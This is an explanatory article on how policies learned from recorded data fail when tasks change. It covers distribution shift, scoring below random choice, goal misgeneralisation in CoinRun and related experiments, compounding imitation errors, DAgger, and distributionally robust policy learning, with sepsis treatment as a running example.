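# When policies learned from past data are used on new tasks: failures, dangers and ways to detect a shift

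## Learning to act from recorded data, and what a changed task means

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Hospitals, robotics laboratories and car makers have long records of skilled people at work, and machine learning can turn these into policies, such as a dosing rule from patient charts, a grasping routine from demonstrations, or a driving policy from road logs. Researchers call the records observational data because the learner did not choose the actions in them and cannot run new trials. Such a policy may do well on the recorded task but badly on a similar one. A few terms are needed to explain why, and the treatment of sepsis can illustrate all of them.

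### The parts of a decision problem

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, and adjust both doses as the patient's condition changes. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists thirteen earlier studies of machine-learned sepsis treatment, eleven of which divided time into four-hour steps.

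At each step the patient is in some *state*. Sun and Tang describe it with 38 entries from the chart, of which 33, such as vital signs and laboratory results, change over time and five do not. These entries are an observation rather than the state itself, since the patient's true condition is hidden, and a neural network estimates the state from the history so far. The *action* is the pair of doses for the next four hours. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible actions, and the top fluid level begins at two litres. The *reward* is a score for the outcome, 100 if the patient survives to discharge or to the end of the record and 0 otherwise. The *horizon* is the number of steps, here at most 20 because each record covers up to 80 hours.

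The return is the sum of the rewards. The *value* of a state is the average return from that state onwards under a given policy, so if the only reward is 100 for survival, a value of 85 means an 85% chance of surviving. The value of an action, such as giving a particular dose, is the average return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Many set-ups also multiply each reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay, which favours quick results.

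### Copying the records, or improving on them

The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions, in this case the clinicians. Behaviour cloning copies this policy by ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the recorded dose as the correct answer. It does not use the outcome. Sun and Tang do this by finding the recorded states most similar to the current one and counting how often clinicians gave each dose in those states. A perfect clone would treat patients only as well as the clinicians did.

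Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards as well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the classic statement of the problem, defines it as the search for the policy with the highest expected return, using a fixed dataset and no further interaction. A typical method estimates the value of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. By combining parts of different cases, it can do better than the people whose decisions were recorded. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a suite of test problems for such methods, calls this stitching. If some records lead from A to B and others from B to C, a policy can get from A to C although no single record does. On a hospital ward, the policy might follow one doctor's opening treatment with another's later doses.

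Stitching needs enough records at the points where the pieces are joined. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the support of the data at a given state as the set of actions whose share of the recorded choices exceeds a small threshold. The set is empty for a state that never occurs in the data. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, applied a similar rule when they built a simulator of sepsis care from the records of about 17,000 patients. They counted a dose as admissible in a state only if clinicians had given it there at least 20 times. Without such a limit, offline methods tend to overvalue actions that are rare in the data.

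When records contain too little about an action, the usual remedy is to try it and observe the result. Reinforcement learning normally works this way. The current policy acts, the learner observes the result, and the policy changes a little each time. But this can take a very large number of trials. In the simulator that Choudhary and colleagues built, five standard algorithms needed between about 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients before their results settled, and the early patients would have received more or less arbitrary doses. Levine and colleagues rule out deploying a partly trained policy on real patients, and they count autonomous driving among the fields where collecting experience by trial is dangerous. In such fields, the policy has to be learned from records of what others did.

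### Why a policy differs from a predictor

A program that reads X-rays can mislabel one image and the next image will be the same as it would have been anyway. A dosing policy has no such insulation. If it withholds fluid at noon, the blood pressure it has to respond to at four o'clock is partly its own doing. Levine and colleagues write the probability of a whole course of events as a product:

p(course) = d₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

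Here s stands for a state and a for an action. d₀ is the chance of each starting state, π is the chance that the policy picks each action, and T, the dynamics, is the chance of each next state given the current state and the dose. If a learned π replaces the clinicians', every state after the first may change, even though d₀ and T stay the same. Supervised learning offers assurance only for inputs like those in training, so one early error can lead to unfamiliar states, where errors compound.

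A second difference is that each row of a chart records one dose and what followed it, but not what would have followed a different dose. A policy must sometimes depart from the clinicians' decisions to do better than they did, so Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as "making and answering counterfactual queries".

How serious the gap is depends on the query. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) separate what-if questions, such as "What if this patient had received a litre instead of half a litre?", from hindsight questions, such as "This patient died after half a litre; would a litre have saved them?" Hindsight questions also take the known outcome into account, and they require a causal model even for a learner that runs its own trials. Choosing a policy only requires answering what-if questions. Schulte and Poupart show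 that a learner can answer these from frequencies in the data as long as it has access to everything the clinicians based their decisions on. If the clinicians acted on something the chart omits (a hidden confounder), the frequencies can be misleading. If they never gave a litre, the data contain no frequencies for that dose.

### Four ways in which a task can change

So far, we have assumed that the policy is used on the same task the data was recorded from. When the task changes, something other than the policy changes, and it is useful to distinguish four cases.

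The *situations* may differ from those in the data. The records that Sun and Tang used come from adults in intensive care. On a children's ward, a policy learned from these records would be given heart rates, blood pressures and body weights that are rare or absent in its data. A new monitor or laboratory method can have a similar effect even when the patients haven't changed, because it gives different readings for the same condition.

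The *dynamics* may differ, so the same action in the same state has a different effect. For example, norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, comes in two formulations, and a dose stated as the tartrate salt is about half as strong as the same number stated as the base. According to the letter *Norepinephrine formulation for equivalent vasopressive score*, half of the 820 respondents to an international survey did not know which formulation their unit used. A charted dose of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute falls in the second-highest of Sun and Tang's five levels. If the figure refers to the salt, the patient is getting the equivalent of 0.15 of the base, which falls one level lower. The study *The impact of norepinephrine dose reporting heterogeneity on mortality prediction* found that the gap in predicted mortality between the two ways of reporting widens as the dose rises.

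The *goal* may differ. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) uses the term reward shift when a user wants the system to pursue a different goal from the one it learned. In sepsis research, for example, Sun and Tang reward survival to discharge or to the end of an 80-hour record, while Choudhary and colleagues reward survival at 90 days. A treatment that keeps patients alive for the first three days but causes later organ damage would look good by the first measure and poor by the second, even with the same patients and drugs.

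Finally, the *available actions* may differ. In 2011 the United States ran short of norepinephrine. The review *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* describes a retrospective study of 27,835 patients in which phenylephrine, a less potent drug, was the most common substitute and in-hospital mortality was higher during the shortage. Because the study was retrospective, it cannot establish that the substitution caused the higher mortality. When a policy's preferred action becomes unavailable like this, the older records may hardly cover the alternatives.

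In practice, several things usually change at once. Sun and Tang's fluid levels are in millilitres, with no adjustment for body weight, so moving the policy to a children's ward would change the dynamics as well as the situations, because half a litre affects a toddler quite differently from an adult. Researchers also classify changes differently. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates starting states from the way a system observes them, and adds changes in how a machine executes the policy, such as lower numerical precision. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing policies under disturbance, includes delays and changes of appearance or meaning that affect several parts of the problem together.

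The distinctions matter because robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues found, in published benchmarks and their own small grid-world experiments, that the ranking of methods depended on which part of the problem changed, and no method was best in every case. They also show that a change can leave no trace in what a system observes. Suppose a robot begins 70% of its runs on the left side of a room, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later, only 30% of runs begin there, but the camera image is mirrored. The robot sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, and the mirroring becomes apparent only when it moves.

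### The shift that a policy causes itself

Even when the task stays the same, with the same hospital, mix of patients, drugs and goal, a learned policy can produce unfamiliar states by its own actions. For example, a policy might give less fluid than the clinicians did and start vasopressors earlier. Within a few steps, its patients would be short of fluid and on a high vasopressor dose, a condition that few patients in the records ever reached. Behaviour cloning can have the same result on a smaller scale, through copying errors.

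Levine and colleagues use the term "distributional shift" for the gap between the recorded data and the states that a new policy visits, and they treat it as the fundamental challenge of the field. Wibowo and colleagues do not call this gap a shift, because they reserve the word for a change in the mechanism that generates events. They consider the gap a consequence of learning. Ni and colleagues also treat incomplete coverage and changed conditions as separate sources of uncertainty.

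This disagreement is partly about terminology, but the remedies differ. Keeping the learned policy close to the clinicians' policy limits how far it can stray from the recorded states, which addresses the shift that the policy causes but not a change in drug formulation. If a policy that copied the clinicians perfectly were moved to a hospital that records doses by the weight of the drug's salt instead of its base, it would order the same numbers as before and give half the intended dose.

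### Random choice as a yardstick

A random policy picks each available action with equal probability, whatever the state. In the dosing problem, it would order at least two litres of fluid in one out of five four-hour steps, whether the patient needed it or would be harmed by it. It is a useful baseline because it uses no knowledge of the task.

Fu and colleagues built it into a measure that makes results comparable across tasks:

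normalised score = 100 × (score − random) / (expert − random)

"Score" is the average return of the policy under test, and "random" is the average return of the random policy over 100 runs. Depending on the task, "expert" is the return of a trained policy, the return of a hand-written controller, or an estimate of the highest possible return. On the resulting scale, a policy that matches the random policy gets 0 and one that matches the expert gets 100. A negative value means the policy did worse than random.

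Scores for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, are scaled so that the return from random actions, −280.18, is 0 and the expert's return, 12,135, is 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses both reference returns. Fu and colleagues reported that behaviour cloning from the records of a partly trained policy had a return of 4,196.4, or 36.1 on this scale. An offline version of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had a return of −581.3 on a related dataset, or −2.4.

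Getting such numbers requires running the policy, which is easy in a simulator. For a hospital policy, researchers usually rely instead on off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under the old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. Fu and colleagues chose simulators for their benchmark because they judged such estimates not yet reliable enough.

The score also depends on its two reference points, the random policy and the expert. In the sepsis simulator of Choudhary and colleagues, 78% of patients survive under random choice, 78% under the clinicians' estimated policy, and 88% under the best possible policy. If the clinicians are used as the expert, the formula divides by roughly zero and the score is meaningless. If the best policy is used instead, an algorithm that reaches 86% survival scores 80. Random choice does so well because the simulator replaces the effect of any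 rare, inadmissible dose with the average effect of the admissible ones. The random policy is in effect choosing among treatments that doctors commonly gave, which is far safer than choosing at random from all 25 on a real ward.

A negative score does not prove that the task has changed, either. In one *D4RL* problem, the policy controls vehicles on a simulated ring road to keep traffic flowing. The data come from a hand-written controller, whose performance is defined as a score of 100. A policy trained on these data by behaviour cloning scored −57.0 on the same road with the same goal.

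## How a learned policy can do worse than random choice

To do worse than random choice, a policy usually has to make a systematic error, by relying on a pattern in the past data that favours the wrong choices in the new task. If what it learned is merely useless there, its score moves towards that of random choice.

### The arithmetic of falling below chance

Suppose a robot puts parcels into a left or a right bin and scores 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Each parcel has a blue or yellow sticker. In the records, blue parcels belonged on the left and yellow ones on the right in 90% of cases. The sticker is a marker, which means it tends to match the correct action but isn't the reason for it. A policy that follows the sticker scores 0.9 on average. At another depot, staff use the colours differently, and the sticker matches the correct bin in only 20% of cases. The same policy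 averages 0.2 there, while random choice averages 0.5 at both depots.

The policy's choices still carry information about the right bin, since doing the opposite would score 0.8. If the camera had failed instead and the robot's choices were unrelated to the parcels, the robot would score about 0.5.

When exactly one of k actions is right, random choice is right 1/k of the time. A policy that follows a marker is right as often as the marker indicates the right action, so it does worse than random choice when that rate is below 1/k. A marker that is right 20% of the time is worse than guessing with two actions, equal to guessing with five, and five times as accurate with 25.

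There is one exception to the rule that ignorance leads only to chance. If a policy's choices are unrelated to which action is right, its expected score is

score = p(1) × r(1) + p(2) × r(2) + … + p(k) × r(k)

where p(a) is how often the policy picks action a and r(a) is how often a is the right one. This equals 1/k if either the policy's choices or the right actions are spread evenly. But a robot that always picks the left bin scores 0.3 if only 30% of the new parcels belong there. That is a systematic error too, although it comes from a fixed habit and not from a misleading marker. In tasks with many steps, a habit can also leave a robot pushing against a wall for ever, where random movements might have freed it.

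A learner may rely on the marker even when a more stable clue is available. If the address on each parcel gave the right bin 75% of the time at both depots, a learner judged on the records would still use the sticker. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports an experiment with almost this structure, in which the task was to sort images of handwritten digits into low and high. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so the shape of the digit could predict the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images.

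A classifier trained the ordinary way was right 87.4% of the time in training but only 17.1% in the test, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0% in the test. The paper's own method looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in both training sets. It scored 66.9% in the test, but it needs at least two sets of records in which the marker's reliability differs. The ordinary classifier's choices didn't affect which image came next, but it fell below chance in the same way as the parcel robot.

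A policy may need the ability to find the right answer to score below chance. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a language model trained to mix two behaviours on multiple-choice questions. One behaviour gave the correct answer to questions with one label and the next letter along, such as B instead of A, to questions with the other label. The second behaviour did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions with one label selected the behaviour that was correct for them. Accuracy on questions with the other label fell to 0.15, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four options. The two sets of questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. The researchers built this failure deliberately, so the result shows that it can happen, but not how often.

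### How far a policy can fall

If we know how different the new task is, we can put a floor under the policy's score. A common measure is the total variation distance, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes as the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have nothing in common. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the distance is δ, then

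value in the new task ≥ value in the old task − δ

Turning the old distribution into the new one requires moving a share δ of the probability from some cases to others. Each case moved can lower the score by at most one point, so the average score can fall by at most δ. For the parcels, the share of cases in which the sticker is right falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so δ is 0.7. The policy's average score therefore can't fall below 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which is what it scores. The policy would be guaranteed to beat random choice only if δ were below 0.4.

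For a policy that acts repeatedly, the distance must cover whole sequences of events, and the total return must lie between 0 and 1. Small differences add up over these sequences. If the chances of each next state differ by at most 0.02, the distance over 20 steps can reach 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33.

δ is hard to estimate. *Pseudo-Trilateral Adversarial Training for Domain Adaptive Traversability Prediction* (2023), a paper on judging which ground a robot can cross, cites a 2010 result by Ben-David and colleagues that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from a finite sample. The bound is also often too pessimistic. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) explains that the bound allows for errors in any set of cases, while a simple decision rule can make errors only in certain patterns. Ben-David and colleagues therefore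 proposed a narrower distance that counts only the differences the available rules could detect and that can be estimated from samples.

But the narrower distance compares only inputs, and a change may not show up in them, as with the mirrored camera image. If half the parcels are blue at both depots and the two depots' parcels otherwise look alike, the distance is zero, even though the stickers now mean something else. To detect this change, somebody has to check where the parcels belong.

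### Preparing for the worst shift in a range

Since the real shift is usually unknown, another approach, called distributionally robust policy learning, is to choose a range of possible shifts and look for the policy whose worst result across that range is best. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) analyses this approach for single decisions about whether to treat someone, such as whether to offer a welfare recipient job training.

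Each record contains a person's characteristics X, whether they received the treatment, and the outcome. The treatment effect τ(x) is the average difference that the treatment makes for people with characteristics x. A policy π gives 1 for "treat" and 0 for "do not treat", and its advantage is

A(π) = E[(2π(X) − 1) × τ(X)]

where E is the average over people. Someone whom the policy treats adds τ to the total, and someone it leaves untreated subtracts τ. A coin flip, with π = ½, has an advantage of zero, and in general A is twice the policy's gain over a coin flip. This makes it a convenient measure here, because a policy whose advantage stays positive throughout the range is certain to beat random choice throughout the range.

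The robust policy is the one that achieves

max over π of min over Q of E_Q[(2π(X) − 1) × τ(X)], with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

P is the distribution of people in the records, Q is a possible new distribution, D measures how far Q is from P, and the radius ρ sets how far the search goes. Mandal uses two such measures, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences, and a third version that judges a policy by its average over the worst-off fraction of people. Since nobody observes τ directly, the method estimates it with two models, one of outcomes and one of who tended to receive the treatment. It combines them so that the estimate's error depends on the product of their errors, so a poor model does less harm if the other is good.

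The main results concern regret, the gap between the learned policy's worst-case advantage and the best that any policy of the same type could achieve. If the two models together learn fast enough, regret shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where n is the number of records and d is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy, so four times as many records roughly halve it. Mandal also gives a second algorithm that learns faster when few people have a treatment effect close to zero, because the right decision is hardest to tell for those people. Depending on how few there are, the rate lies between 1/√n and 1/n. The proof covers the KL divergence at any radius and the chi-squared divergence at small radii, but not the worst-off-fraction version. All these results assume that there is no hidden confounder and that every kind of person in the records had some chance of being treated and some chance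 of not being treated.

They also cover only the shifts in the chosen range. In that range, the mix of people can change, but the treatment's effect on a person with given characteristics stays the same. A policy that treated exactly the people the treatment helps could then never do worse than a coin flip, whatever the mix, because every decision would be right. The method therefore protects against imperfect estimates and overly simple policies when the population changes, but it offers no guarantee against a shift like the one at the second depot, where the same sticker came to mean something else.

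Mandal's experiment nevertheless tests such a reversal, using simulated data modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, with three counties for training and three for testing. In the training counties, each year of schooling above the local average added 8 to 12 percentage points to the effect of job training on employment, while in the test counties it subtracted about as much. The version that protects the worst-off 30% did significantly better than standard learning in test counties such as Alameda and Butte. This result is encouraging, but the theorems don't explain it, because the reversal lies outside the range they cover.

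Even if the range includes the right kind of shift, it may be too small. Suppose we apply the method to the parcels and let the sticker's rate of agreement vary. With a KL radius of 0.4, the value in Mandal's experiment, the range extends from the recorded 90% down to about 55%. Following the sticker beats a coin flip throughout this range, so the robust policy follows it and scores 0.2 at the new depot. The radius would have to be about 1.36 to include the real shift. But any radius of 0.51 or more includes 50% agreement, so no policy that uses the sticker can guarantee a better score than a coin flip. The robust policy would then ignore the sticker and score 0.5 everywhere, including at depots where following it would still have scored 0.9.

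Mandal leaves the analyst to choose the radius, and suggests that future methods might set it using a small sample of the new population or the differences between existing sites. Either approach would need evidence about how tasks change, which the original records may not contain.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Besides relying on the wrong clue for a single decision, a policy can learn the wrong goal and pursue it skilfully over many steps. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the policy no longer does anything sensible.

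Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The policy learned by playing, not from records, for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was at the far right in all of them. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the character still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

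Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor either one. To find out more precisely what the policy had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 cases in which the character reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so it was not aiming for the wall where the coin used to be.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their policy on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The policy got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude controller that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, so most of the coins the trained policy got probably lay in its path. That controller is not a random policy in the sense used here, since it never goes left. The CoinRun results are therefore evidence that a policy can keep its skills while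 losing its goal, but not that it can do worse than random choice.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a score below random. A simulated agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, gaining points for each correct visit and losing points for each wrong one. During training by trial and error, a partner often showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers later turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, ending far below the 0 or 1 that it would usually have earned by doing nothing or moving at random. The agent's skill at navigation made the result worse, because it reached the wrong spheres efficiently. It could observe its losses but had not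 learned to change course in response.

The simplest remedy is to train on some situations in which the two goals require different actions. In CoinRun, results improved greatly when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the policy to find them wherever they were in the test levels.

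The share of training levels that must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one varies, however. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary training on three maze games. In one game, a policy learned the right goal when about 1% of the levels distinguished the two goals, but the other two games needed about 10%. They explain that rare levels have little influence because, if the goals differ in only 1% of levels, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most 1% of the maximum average reward, and training may stop before it corrects such a small loss.

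As a remedy, they train the policy on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that a policy within a small margin of the optimum by this measure is within the same margin for any mix of the available levels. In the maze where the wrong goal was to reach a corner, practical versions of the method succeeded when 1% of the levels separated the right goal from the wrong one, while ordinary training failed. These versions became unreliable when such levels were rarer. When there were none, the methods worked only if the program could create some by editing other levels.

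A learner with fixed records can't create such levels. If every recorded coin is at the right-hand end, the records support both goals equally well, and choosing between them requires other information. Armstrong and colleagues got that information from a person. Their program collected images from 50 of the new levels, without rewards, and derived two candidate goals. The person chose between them by looking at two pictures, and the policy then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels. It got the coin in 71.70% of cases. A version that pursued both candidate goals without human input got it in 65.42%. The method is proprietary, and it requires practice in the new setting, which a hospital could not allow.

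It would help to know in advance which wrong goal a policy is likely to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences learned early in training persisted after later training on a different goal. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more there. Each agent's choices seem to be consistent, but no simple rule yet predicts them across tasks.

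### What beating random choice is worth

Random choice is a useful baseline because it needs no data or tuning, and when exactly one action is right, its score stays the same however the task changes. A score reliably below this baseline suggests that the policy has a systematic error, which more training on the same records may well reinforce.

A score above random choice means much less than a score below it. A car that steers at random leaves the road within seconds, so a driving policy that crashes after ten minutes would easily beat it. A treatment can also do better than random dosing and still be unsafe.

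The comparison also depends on how many actions the designer lists. Suppose the parcel robot could also choose from eight bins that are never right. Random choice would then score 0.1 instead of 0.5. The policy that follows the sticker would make the same mistakes at the new depot and still score 0.2, but that would now be twice the random score.

It is often fairer to compare a policy with current practice or a simple default than with random choice, because the policy would replace one of those. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) does this for programs that adjust computing resources to demand. The researchers trained controllers on one pattern of demand and tested them on five others. One of the better controllers never missed its service targets under constant, periodic or steadily rising demand, but it had 13.7 violations under bursts and 19.1 under sudden surges.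 A well-tuned rule that responded only to the current processor load did better than many of the learned controllers. The paper attributes this to the rule not being trained on any particular pattern, although it did need tuning.

Similar results appear in other fields. In *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* (2025), a learned teaching policy handled a change in the population of simulated students less well than a simple heuristic did. The loss was largest when the policy moved from easier students to harder ones. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites a study in which learned methods for solving optimisation problems failed on unfamiliar kinds of problem, while classical methods remained reliable. Comparing the learned methods only with random choice could have missed these weaknesses.

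Current practice and simple defaults also have to be judged on the new task. Clinicians' results in adult intensive care are weak evidence of how well they would treat children, and a default that is harmless in one task may be dangerous in another. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait for help, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and a patient with sepsis needs prompt treatment.

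## Compounding mistakes and overvalued untried actions

When a cloned driving policy drifts towards the verge, it becomes more likely to make further mistakes, because careful drivers rarely drift and the records contain few examples of steering back. Offline reinforcement learning also has to estimate the value of actions that nobody took, and it tends to choose the ones it has overestimated. Either problem can ruin a policy even on the recorded task, and a change of task can make both worse.

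### From one mistake to many

Suppose a cloned policy runs for T steps and loses at most one point on each bad step. Let ε be the chance that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the number of extra points the clone loses can grow with the square of T, up to a limit of εT².

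Until its first mistake, the clone passes through the same states as the expert, so ε describes it correctly. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most εT. After a mistake, the clone may be in a state that the expert never visited, where ε tells us nothing, so we have to assume the worst. The worst case is a run in which every step is bad, which costs T points. Multiplying the two gives

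extra cost ≤ εT × T = εT²

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at every step and never recovers from its first one. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over 100 steps gives about 37 bad steps on average. If the policy recovers at once, each mistake spoils only one step, and the average is 1.

| Steps (T) | Bad steps if it recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers | Upper limit εT² |
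|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

If a policy never recovers from a mistake, doubling the length of a short run roughly quadruples the number of bad steps. In long runs the number grows more slowly, because a run of T steps can't contain more than T bad ones.

Some policies reach the limit, although it looks too pessimistic next to these figures. Over 50 steps, an average error of 1% could mean a 50% chance of a mistake at the first step and none later. Half of all runs would then be bad from beginning to end, giving an average of 25 bad steps per run, exactly εT². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites an example from sequence prediction, in which an error lasts until another error cancels it. With an error rate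 of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

These figures assume that the clone works on the recorded task. On a new task, the error rate may be higher from the first step. If it is 10% instead of 1%, a policy that never recovers averages 91 bad steps out of 100, and one that recovers at once averages 10.

### Letting an expert correct the learner

Ross and Bagnell's limit is quadratic because the records don't show how to recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). DAgger first clones the expert in the usual way. The learner then acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each state the learner reached. The program adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process.

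The cost now depends on how much harm a single wrong action does if the expert takes over afterwards. Call the largest such harm u. Imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes. If the learner keeps control for one more step, nothing changes when the two agree on that step, and the cost rises by at most u when they disagree. Extending the learner's control in this way over all T steps gives

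extra cost ≤ uTε

Here ε is the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner itself reaches. With ε at 1% and T at 100, the limit is 1 if u is 1, and 10 if a mistake loses ten points before the expert corrects it. If even the expert can't recover, as when a car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is again quadratic in T. Getting ε down to 1% may also be harder than in cloning, because the learner has to match the expert in a wider range of states.

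Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which karts can fall off a floating track. A linear controller learned from a person's demonstrations to steer using a coarse image of the game, adjusting its steering five times a second. When it learned only from the person's own laps, adding more laps did not make it fall less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, it almost stopped falling after five rounds of training, each of which added about one lap of data, and after 15 rounds it no longer fell.

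They also cloned a planning program that played Super Mario Bros., and the cloned character often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its records contained no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger fixed this because the learner got stuck during training and the planner supplied the correct action.

However, DAgger requires someone to run an unfinished policy. In a hospital, that policy would treat patients while a doctor noted what they would have done instead. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) say that access to such an expert, or to a simulator for repeated trials, is often too expensive or even impossible for safety-critical systems. A learner that has only fixed records can use neither an expert nor a simulator.

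### When the growth is linear, quadratic or exponential

The older analysis starts from a given error rate. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead ask how well a cloned policy can perform after training on n demonstrations, and find that the quadratic growth often disappears. Their result applies to training with the log loss, a common choice, which equals log(1/p) when the policy gave the recorded action a probability of p.

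Ross and Bagnell's argument multiplies the chance of a mistake per step by T to limit the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues limit the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run directly. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's return − clone's return ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the range of the total reward in a run, and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner can choose from. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations limit the loss to a tenth of R, regardless of the number of steps in a run. This limit stays the same for longer runs if the only reward comes at the end, as with survival, but it grows linearly if every step can earn a point, because R then equals the number of steps, T.

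Quadratic growth returns in two situations. The first is when a policy has separate parameters for every step, because the number of candidate policies then multiplies with each step, though in practice nearly all policies use the same network throughout. The second is when the expert varies their actions at random. The loss then shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so if every step can earn a point, a run twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the loss the same. Hospital records may resemble this second case, since clinicians often treat the same charted condition differently.

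Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After they scaled the rewards to a common range, longer runs did not increase the loss. But the theory assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidate policies. The linear controller in the kart game probably could not match a person's steering exactly, which may be one reason more laps did not help it.

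Continuous actions, such as steering angles, raise another difficulty because the clone will almost never output exactly the same number as the expert. It is therefore wrong at almost every step if only exact matches count as correct, however small its errors are. How well it performs then depends on whether small errors fade or grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's small errors can grow exponentially, even in a system where the effect of any single push soon dies away. Their proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. In each system, the expert's corrections keep that system steady but would destabilise the other one. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. A learner that imitates the expert closely destabilises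 one of the systems, and its small errors grow.

For smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same random noise in every state, the error in use can be larger than the error on the expert's states by a factor proportional to 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 131, and over 200 steps it is more than 17,000. The proof depends only on the form of the policy, not on how it learned from the records, so it covers offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning.

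Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. Random control inputs caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and random inputs eventually did better than every learned policy. As with the clone on the simulated ring road, the task had not changed. The researchers designed this system to be hard, however, and Foster and colleagues' tests on a walking robot show that continuous actions need not make errors grow in this way.

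In the same simulation, the error was smaller with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise. It was smaller still when the policy carried out four or eight planned actions before observing the state again, a technique called action chunking. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path. Without such demonstrations, no method can rule out exponential growth of the error in a system that is unstable on its own.

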